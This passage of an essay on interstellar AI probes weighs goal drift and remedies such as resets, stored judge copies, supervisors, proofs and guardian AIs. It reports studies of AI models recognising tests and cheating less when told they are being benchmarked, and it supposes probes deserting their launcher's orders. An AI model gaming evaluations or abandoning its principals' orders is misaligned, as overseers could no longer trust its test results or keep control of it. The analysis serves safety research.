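The simplest remedy is to build a machine that cannot learn. Ellery and Eiben would train their lunar machines' neural networks in advance and then print them with fixed connections. The machines could receive messages but not send them to one another, so they could not pool their computing power. Ellery's group has built a circuit of two artificial neurons that steers a small robot around obstacles, and Ellery and Eiben suggest the 302 neurons of a nematode worm as a possible minimum size. Such a network might be enough on the Moon, where people can take over, but not for a probe that has to work out why the steel at a new star is brittle.

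A larger fixed network could do more, but fixing the connections would not stop all drift. The connections in Menon and colleagues' models did not change during the experiment, but the models still drifted because of what was in their working memory.

Another remedy is to reset the AI regularly to a state that its builders have tested. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drifting in each year of continuous experience. Over the 500 years that Freitas's factory takes to build a probe, the risk would reach 39 per cent. With a reset every year, the chance that the system in charge had drifted would never exceed 0.1 per cent. But each reset erases what the AI has learned, and at another star there is no one to teach it again. It could leave itself notes, but notes can pass on drift too. Formation Research, which studies how harmful arrangements could become permanent, adds that a restart returns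 an AI's goals to an earlier setting that may no longer fit the world.

Resets are therefore best for routine jobs that need little memory, such as running a furnace. For hard decisions, Forethought suggests storing a copy of the original AI and starting it only when the probe needs a ruling. The copy has had no time to drift, and carrying it requires only storage and some computing power. But the copy has to learn what the reef is before it can rule, and the probe's experienced AI, which may have drifted, chooses what to tell it.

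The probe could start many copies of the judge, give them the evidence in different orders, and let some of them decide how to brief the others. Five pieces of evidence have only 120 possible orders, so the probe could try them all. If the verdict changes with the order, the probe has learned that its goal does not settle the case, though it still has to act.

Forethought expects an institution with complicated goals to prefer one central interpreter whose rulings everyone follows, as far as communication allows. Distant probes could not wait for a ruling from home, so each star system would need its own interpreter, and their rulings could diverge. Forethought proposes that every branch carry the same procedure for settling these differences if the branches meet again. The procedure could restore agreement, but it could not repair a reef that one branch had already mined.

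A probe can also take a vote among several AIs with slightly different experience. As with copies of the blueprint, voting removes random errors but not errors with a common cause. If learning about the reef changes all the AIs in the same way, they will agree, and the vote will not correct the change.

To guard against a shared cause of failure, Forethought suggests putting the experienced AI under supervisors that see less of what it sees. They might not follow every decision, but they could block a disastrous one. This would be awkward at another star, where much of what the probe has to do would seem strange by the standards of home. A supervisor that wrongly blocked one sound decision in 1,000 would block about ten if the factory had to make 10,000 important ones, and the probe would have no one to appeal to. A supervisor that learned enough to avoid these mistakes would be exposed to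 the same influences as the AI it was watching. To get around this, Forethought suggests a tool that reads the AI's internal workings and reports a change of goals without passing on the reasons for it.

When a probe has to improvise, fixed networks fail first, and resets fail wherever the work takes longer to learn than the time between them. Judges and supervisors still work, but only as well as they understand the new situation. Forethought's procedure for research is a reasonable compromise. The institution would find the smallest change that gives a trusted AI the skill it needs, test the result, and have less exposed copies approve each new design. A factory with centuries to spare could follow this procedure, but a factory in a race might not have time.

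When its judges disagree, an institution can also avoid deciding the hardest cases by choosing an option that is clearly not a catastrophe, even if it is not the best. For a probe, this usually means leaving. If the judges could not agree about something at one star in 1,000, the lineage would give up only 0.1 per cent of the galaxy's stars by leaving all of those alone. But this works only if the probe recognises that a case is hard, and it will not wake the judges if it mistakes the reef for ordinary chemistry.

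Forethought concludes that, more likely than not, an institution could eliminate internal drift almost entirely if it wanted to, but it is less sure of this than of its claim that information can last. It has no list of every possible source of drift, and it is most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth and is willing to stagnate, neither of which a lineage of probes can do.

### What a proof can establish

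All of these remedies start with an AI tested before launch. The strongest check on software is a formal proof, in which a computer confirms every logical step in showing that the program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. A proof covers every situation the specification describes, while testing covers only some of the situations the program might meet.

Such proofs used to take experts years to write, but AI has made the work much faster. In 2026 AI agents wrote computer-checked proofs of two difficult results, Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. These proofs are about mathematics, not probe software, but the method of checking is the same. A launcher in a hurry would have little reason to send unproved code for copying blueprints, comparing hashes or counting offspring.

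A proof cannot show that the specification matches what the launcher meant. Suppose the specification is that no probe ever builds more than two probes, and the software provably obeys it. A probe could still build ten factories, each of which builds two probes, because a factory is not a probe. The proof would be correct, but the population would grow far faster than the launcher intended.

Mathematicians trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem agreed for centuries on exactly what they had to prove, which was that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means to protect people. If a probe kept its goals in a separate file, engineers could rule out one kind of drift by proving that no other part of the software ever alters the file, but they could not prove that the file contains the right goals.

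### Tests that an AI can recognize

Without a specification, launchers would have to judge an AI's goals mainly from its behaviour, and recent models often notice when they are being tested. Anthropic's investigations found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the most aware of their situation of all its recent models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The company acknowledges that this affects how confident it can be that they are safe. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

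Anthropic also looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, and found them in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. These figures come from cheema, who objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

The evidence on the direction of change is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task that tempts models to cheat. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions opened by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the result very tentative.

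But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted its performance in opposite directions. This may be compatible with peralice's result, since the line in that experiment mentioned behaviour and so hinted at what the test was measuring. Either way, a test result depends partly on what the model thinks the tester wants to know, and that will be different at a distant star.

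A probe would find it especially easy to tell a test from a real mission. During a full rehearsal in the home solar system, any machine that can navigate between stars could tell from the sky that it had not left. The launcher could feed it false sensor data, but would have to keep this up for a thousand years. Forethought notes that a system could behave well in every test and badly only on inputs that testers cannot produce. It suggests using testers at least as capable as the AI, who could spot the clues that give a test away, and tools that reveal if the AI is trying to work out whether it is being tested.

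Without such tools, longer testing may not help much. Suppose one design in ten has bad goals, and half of those recognize every test and behave well in it. Testing can eliminate the other half, which reduces the risk from 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent. Another century of the same tests would not reduce it further.

### How much of the checking could AI speed up?

AI has found faster ways to write proofs, and it might also find better ways to check goals. Someone would still have to judge its ideas, which AI does not yet do well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time.

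Almost no model did clearly better than chance. The margin of error for each model was about ten percentage points, so their ranking means little. Skill at other work did not seem to help, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to chance despite being among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

A larger test had a similar result. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgments of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a conference, against the reviewers' soundness scores. The models were persistently too optimistic about whether a proposal would work, which is a dangerous bias in anyone approving a launch.

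These results could soon be out of date, since models have improved quickly at other tasks. But proofs may remain easier to check than safety proposals. A computer can check a proof at once, so an AI can try again until it succeeds. For safety proposals, the best standard Baig and colleagues could find was the opinion of experts, who often disagreed. Before discussing the proposals with one another, the researchers agreed on only 53 per cent of pairs.

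Proving software correct could therefore take much less time. A full rehearsal of the factory could not be shortened nearly as much, because machines have to mine, wear out and build their replacements at their own pace. Extra computing power does not help with checking goals until the launcher has decided what goals it wants and found a test that an AI cannot pass by pretending to have them. A launcher in a race might finish the proofs, see that checking the goals would take an unknown amount of time, and launch without doing it.

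### Flaws that were there at launch

Every safeguard in the lineage compares a probe with the version that left home. If that version has bad goals, error-correcting codes repair any damage to those goals, and the hash check still passes. A reset returns the AI to the same goals, and the stored judge applies them to each new case. Inspectors from other branches would find nothing wrong, because they have the same goals too.

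Formation Research makes the same point about governments. In North Korea, each change of leader brought some variation in health, personality and ability, but a digital ruler with good error correction could keep a bad regime unchanged. Among other remedies, the group proposes adding random errors to such a system, restarting it regularly and designing it to wear out.

None of these would work well in a probe. Random errors would bring back mutation and the danger of runaway copying. A restart would help only if the goals were sound at launch. A lineage that wears out would do less harm, but it would still pursue the wrong goals until it stopped.

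A launcher's effort would probably do most good in checking the seed probe's goals before launch. In the 23-generation plan, with one lasting error per billion copies, about 2,200 of the newest 94 billion probes would carry a mutation. If the seed probe had a 1 per cent chance of leaving with bad goals, the expected number of probes with bad goals would be 940 million. That chance would have to fall to about 1 in 43 million for launch flaws to be as small a problem as mutations.

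## What values would end up in control

The goals that end up governing a galaxy depend on whether the launcher chose them carefully and whether the probes kept them, so there are four possible outcomes. A careful launcher might spend centuries thinking about unfamiliar minds and send a rule that protects a slow-thinking reef, while a hurried one might send a rule that protects only its own descendants.

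| | Probes keep the goals | Probes lose the goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Considered at launch** | Every probe leaves the reefs alone for as long as the lineage lasts. | Early probes leave the reefs alone. After a mutation or goal drift, later ones mine them. |
| **Rushed at launch** | Every probe mines the reefs it finds, and its descendants never stop. | Early probes mine the reefs. Later ones vary from branch to branch, and a few may spare them by accident. |

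Long deliberation doesn't guarantee that a launcher will choose sound goals, and a hasty launcher may choose them by luck. Suppose the goals have a 50 per cent chance of being sound at launch and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of lasting. Each combination then has a probability of 25 per cent. If more accurate copying raises the chance of lasting to 99 per cent, the probability of the best outcome, sound goals that last, rises to 49.5 per cent, but so does the probability that unsound goals last.

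### How far competition decides

The launcher's choice matters less if competition changes the settlers regardless of what their founders wanted. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson applies his earlier frontier model to our descendants a million years from now. He assumes that technology has stopped improving and that everyone has it.

A stable central government could prevent this reshaping if it acted in time, kept all settlers alike and had each of them police its neighbours. While the home region is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer, more advanced expeditions to overrun settlers who break the rules. Once growth slows, the pursuers have no better ships than the fugitives, so threats from home stop working. If enough different kinds of settler are already moving away fast enough, selection fills the front with those who spend almost nothing on luxuries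 and ignore what happens to a star after they have launched from it.

Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that the assumptions behind this forecast will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

Selection has much less influence far behind the frontier. A lineage can leave a few settlers at some of its stars without slowing down much, and those settlers can later fill the surrounding region. Hanson thinks their values will be "somewhat arbitrary". He also expects them to keep what they hold, because conquering even a moderately developed star would use more resources than it gained.

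Suppose one lineage makes up 90 per cent of the frontier but leaves settlers at only 1 star in 100, while another makes up 10 per cent and leaves them at 1 star in 5. For every 1,000 stars the frontier passes, the first lineage leaves settlers at 9 and the second at 20. If both then spread equally well into the empty stars, the second gets about 69 per cent of the region. If leaving settlers slowed the second lineage down, its share of the frontier would shrink, so it could not repeat this forever.

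A civilization with other aims could start the same way. Suppose two neighbouring civilizations start expanding at the same time. One wants to fill star systems with happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. The first can behave exactly like the second until its probes reach the farthest galaxies, then turn to its real purpose.

In the meantime, its probes need only carry the instruction to do so, which might add one part in a billion to their stored data. Since memory is a small part of a probe, the extra mass might slow the journey by one part in a trillion. When the rival had travelled 10 billion light years, the first civilization would be about a hundredth of a light year behind. Random delays from collisions or the uneven spacing of stars would matter far more.

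By Ord's figures, cosmic expansion puts everything beyond 16.5 billion light years out of reach, so the race ends long before the penalty would matter. It would matter in an endless universe, because after a trillion trillion light years the first civilization would be a trillion light years behind and its rival would have surrounded it.

One part in a billion of Freitas's blueprint is about 9,000 bits, less than a page of text. That is too short to define a good life, but long enough to hold an instruction for a probe to wait for further orders. A definition a hundred thousand times longer would take up only about a hundred megabytes.

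The argument that carrying goals sets a launcher back very little is persuasive, but choosing those goals takes time. If probes fly at nearly the speed of light, a launcher that spends 1,000 years choosing falls 1,000 light years behind, which is 100,000 times the distance lost by carrying the instruction. If a rival lives 10 light years away, a launcher that starts more than about ten years after it will find the rival's probes already in its own system.

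Cautious values are at a particular disadvantage, because a launcher that is afraid of spreading suffering has to find out whether its probes might cause any, while one that just wants more of something can leave at once. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* argues that some values suit expansion better than others and that, other things being equal, we should expect those values to be more common among the civilizations that expand most.

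A race can also use up the resources the winner wanted. The benevolent civilization would have to burn stars for speed as its rival did, though it could stop once few unclaimed stars remained. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete with "locust-like" ones, meaning the pursuit of growth and power for their own sake. One commenter guessed that leaving such values unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value, but thought civilizations would need serious safeguards if stars were hard to defend.

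A machine with bad goals can use the strategy of expanding first just as well as one with good goals. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, argues that selection would at least eliminate pointless goals, because a machine that wanted as many spaceships as possible would easily defeat one that wanted as many paperclips as possible. But this assumes that the paperclip machine starts making paperclips straight away. If it builds spaceships first and leaves the paperclips until the end, it is as hard to beat as the benevolent civilization.

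### When the first claims last

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is an example from the past. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land. Their numbers grew, and they tended to win conflicts with hunter-gatherers over territory.

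Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. A strong defensive advantage would let a group ignore its competitors without losing its place in the future. Similarly, some remote islanders, perhaps including the Andamanese, remained hunter-gatherers because farmers could not yet reach them by sea.

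If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

If each of the three conditions has a probability of one half, their combined probability is 12.5 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, someone would need to be nearly 80 per cent confident that each condition in turn fails. Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers, but concludes that ruling out an evolutionary future would be a serious mistake.

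Distance makes government and coordination harder, so a launcher would probably have to rely on defence. But effective defence protects every settler's goals, whatever they are. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that if star systems are easy to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. The groups that are most powerful when settlement begins will stay powerful if the first to arrive can claim a star, while the richest groups will stay powerful if governments auction the stars. Later trades and gifts could change who owns what, but the final division would still depend heavily on the initial one.

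Forethought also expects values to change less than they have in the past. Rulers have always died, and their successors have often disagreed with them. AI systems need not die, and a launcher could design the inhabitants of each new settlement to share its views, so it would not need to police them. Moral progress could stop if it depends on new generations who grow up without their elders' opinions built in.

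A launcher might reach this point without intending to. Forethought describes a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Twenty-seven such steps cover more than a billion years. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of failing, the government would have about a 76 per cent chance of completing them all. A hurried launcher that sends out probes with temporary goals, intending to replace those goals later, could start a similar process.

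### Should a launcher want its goals preserved?

People who favour exact preservation can point to values worth keeping, such as basic human rights. Forethought notes that leaving values open to change can itself seem reckless, since a fascist regime might take over later. But most past societies would have preserved something their descendants came to regret. For example, a launcher in 1700 might well have sent out probes whose values permitted slavery.

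One compromise is to preserve a procedure for revising goals. In its earlier work on lock-in, Forethought suggests that an institution could resist every influence except a few it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A lineage built this way could revise its goals about reefs, but only by following the procedure. It would need to copy the procedure as accurately as any other goal, because an error in it could allow almost any change.

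How well a procedure for reflecting on values works depends on whether careful thinkers would end up agreeing. Assadi gives three reasons why they might. Many moral disagreements may be about facts, there may be moral truths that anyone can discover, or people's values may match after the right kind of reflection. If one of these is correct, a launcher with poor initial ideas could still send a good procedure, and distant branches could reach the same answers without communicating. Otherwise, the starting values still matter, and branches that reflect separately may end up with different values even if each follows the procedure perfectly.

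Others think a lineage with bad goals would do better to lose them. Count sound goals that last as 1, unsound goals that last as −b, and whatever drift produces as 0. If p is the chance that the goals are sound at launch, accurate copying improves the expected result only when

p > b/(1 + b).

A launcher whose goals have an even chance of being sound should therefore want accurate copying only if b is less than 1, meaning that unsound goals would do less harm than sound goals would do good. If checking raises the chance to 90 per cent, accurate copying is worthwhile if b is less than 9. A launcher that has done less checking has a weaker case for making its goals permanent.

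Setting the result of drift at 0 is a guess about where drift leads. Most random changes to a detailed goal would probably damage it, and selection would then favour the changes that help a lineage spread. Mercy towards reefs would tend to disappear, and so would cruelty if it used up time and material. Under strong competition, drift should lead towards indifference, which would be an improvement if the probes had set out to cause suffering and a loss if they had set out to prevent it. Selection would not remove a goal that does not hinder its lineage, so a cruel goal that the probes put off until the end could survive.

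Selection can also favour behaviour that looks virtuous. Hanson suggests that an intense race might reward close cooperation within "threads", chains of related settlements that keep outsiders away and avoid sending two probes to the same star. But loyalty to relatives would not protect anything outside the thread, such as a reef. Assadi accepts that evolution has produced many good things, but warns that fitness and moral desirability are "two different properties".

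### Neighbours with different goals

Neighboring settlements will have different values if their lineages drift apart or come from launchers that never agreed. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* argues that settling even one other star system would probably start an expansion that leads to independent civilizations across the galaxy.

Torres expects constant fear and war among civilizations that settle space. The objection in the reply to Torres is that aggression and territoriality are products of biological evolution, which such civilizations would have left behind. This is hard to reconcile with the reply's claim that spaceship makers would defeat paperclip makers. If selection among settlers is strong enough to eliminate a goal, it could also favour aggression.

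The reply is more convincing about weapons. Torres mentions some that could destroy whole galaxies, but scattering the stars of the Milky Way would require turning the mass of more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy and would take at least ten million years.

A single government could not keep the peace between stars, because messages would take too long. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) cites an observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months. A message from Earth to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take more than four years.

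If stars are easy to defend, independent settlements could live in peace, but none could stop a neighbour from creating suffering on a vast scale. If each of 100 billion settled stars had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing this, about 100 would.

Forethought proposes putting a guardian AI on every probe and making it more powerful than anything else in the new settlement. No probe could leave a star without a copy of the guardian. The guardian would also forbid wasteful racing and prevent the few acts that could endanger other settlements or cause extreme suffering. Otherwise the inhabitants would govern themselves. Launchers couldn't add guardians later, because a rogue settlement might outrun or overpower them, so the first launch might have to wait until the launchers had agreed on the rules.

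Forethought acknowledges that bad rules could become permanent, that the guardians would need to watch people closely, and that a bug in a shared design would affect every settlement. Using several designs would limit the damage if a failure stays local, but would make things worse if one rogue settlement can endanger all the others. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, there is about a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent designs has one.

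Forethought would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the guardians would enforce only their narrow rules. Rival launchers might find such a guarantee hard to trust. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote honest-looking software that cheated when verifying nuclear disarmament. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material would pass as a warhead. A launcher could hide a similar trick in a guardian it helped build.

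### Probes that claim stars and wait for orders

A launcher that fears both haste and delay could send probes at once to claim and defend stars, and decide later what to do with them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes small spacecraft that would carry an AI and tiny robots, set up industry on arrival, and build an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

Radio messages travel faster than probes, so the launcher could keep deliberating after launch and still send its decisions in time for the probe's arrival. For a star 50,000 light years away, it would have about 505 years if the probe flew at 99 per cent of the speed of light, or 450,000 years if the probe flew at a tenth of the speed of light.

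For a star 10 light years away, the faster probe leaves a margin of only about five weeks. But a star like the Sun shines for around 10 billion years, so leaving a nearby one unused for 1,000 years wastes only about a ten-millionth of its light.

However, the orders might never come. The civilization at home could collapse or fail to agree, and cosmic expansion will eventually stop messages from reaching the most distant settlements. The launcher therefore has to decide before launch what the probes will do if no orders arrive. If they are told to wait forever, their stars may go unused, but any other instruction may still leave them pursuing a goal chosen in haste.

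The orders, like any signed updates, would be only as safe as the people who held the signing keys. Forethought thinks that would-be dictators are more likely than most people to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. The longer the launcher deliberates, the more time such people have to seize power. Giving separate groups control of different regions would make each key less valuable, but the regions might then end up with conflicting goals.

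The probes might also stop obeying the launcher. Waiting is a restraint, like a limit on copying, and a probe that loses this restraint can use its star while its neighbours leave theirs idle. If probes at 100 billion stars each wait 500 years, they wait 50 trillion probe-years in total. For the launcher to expect fewer than one deserter, each probe's risk of deserting must stay below 1 in 50 trillion a year. A probe could also desert without malfunctioning, because an AI that has run a star system for centuries might decide that a distant civilization no longer has any right to command it.

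Deserters, like mutants, would do the most damage early in the expansion, while unclaimed stars were still within reach. Once loyal probes held and could defend all the surrounding stars, a deserter would gain only its own star. But the first deserters would be the closest to home and the easiest to pursue.
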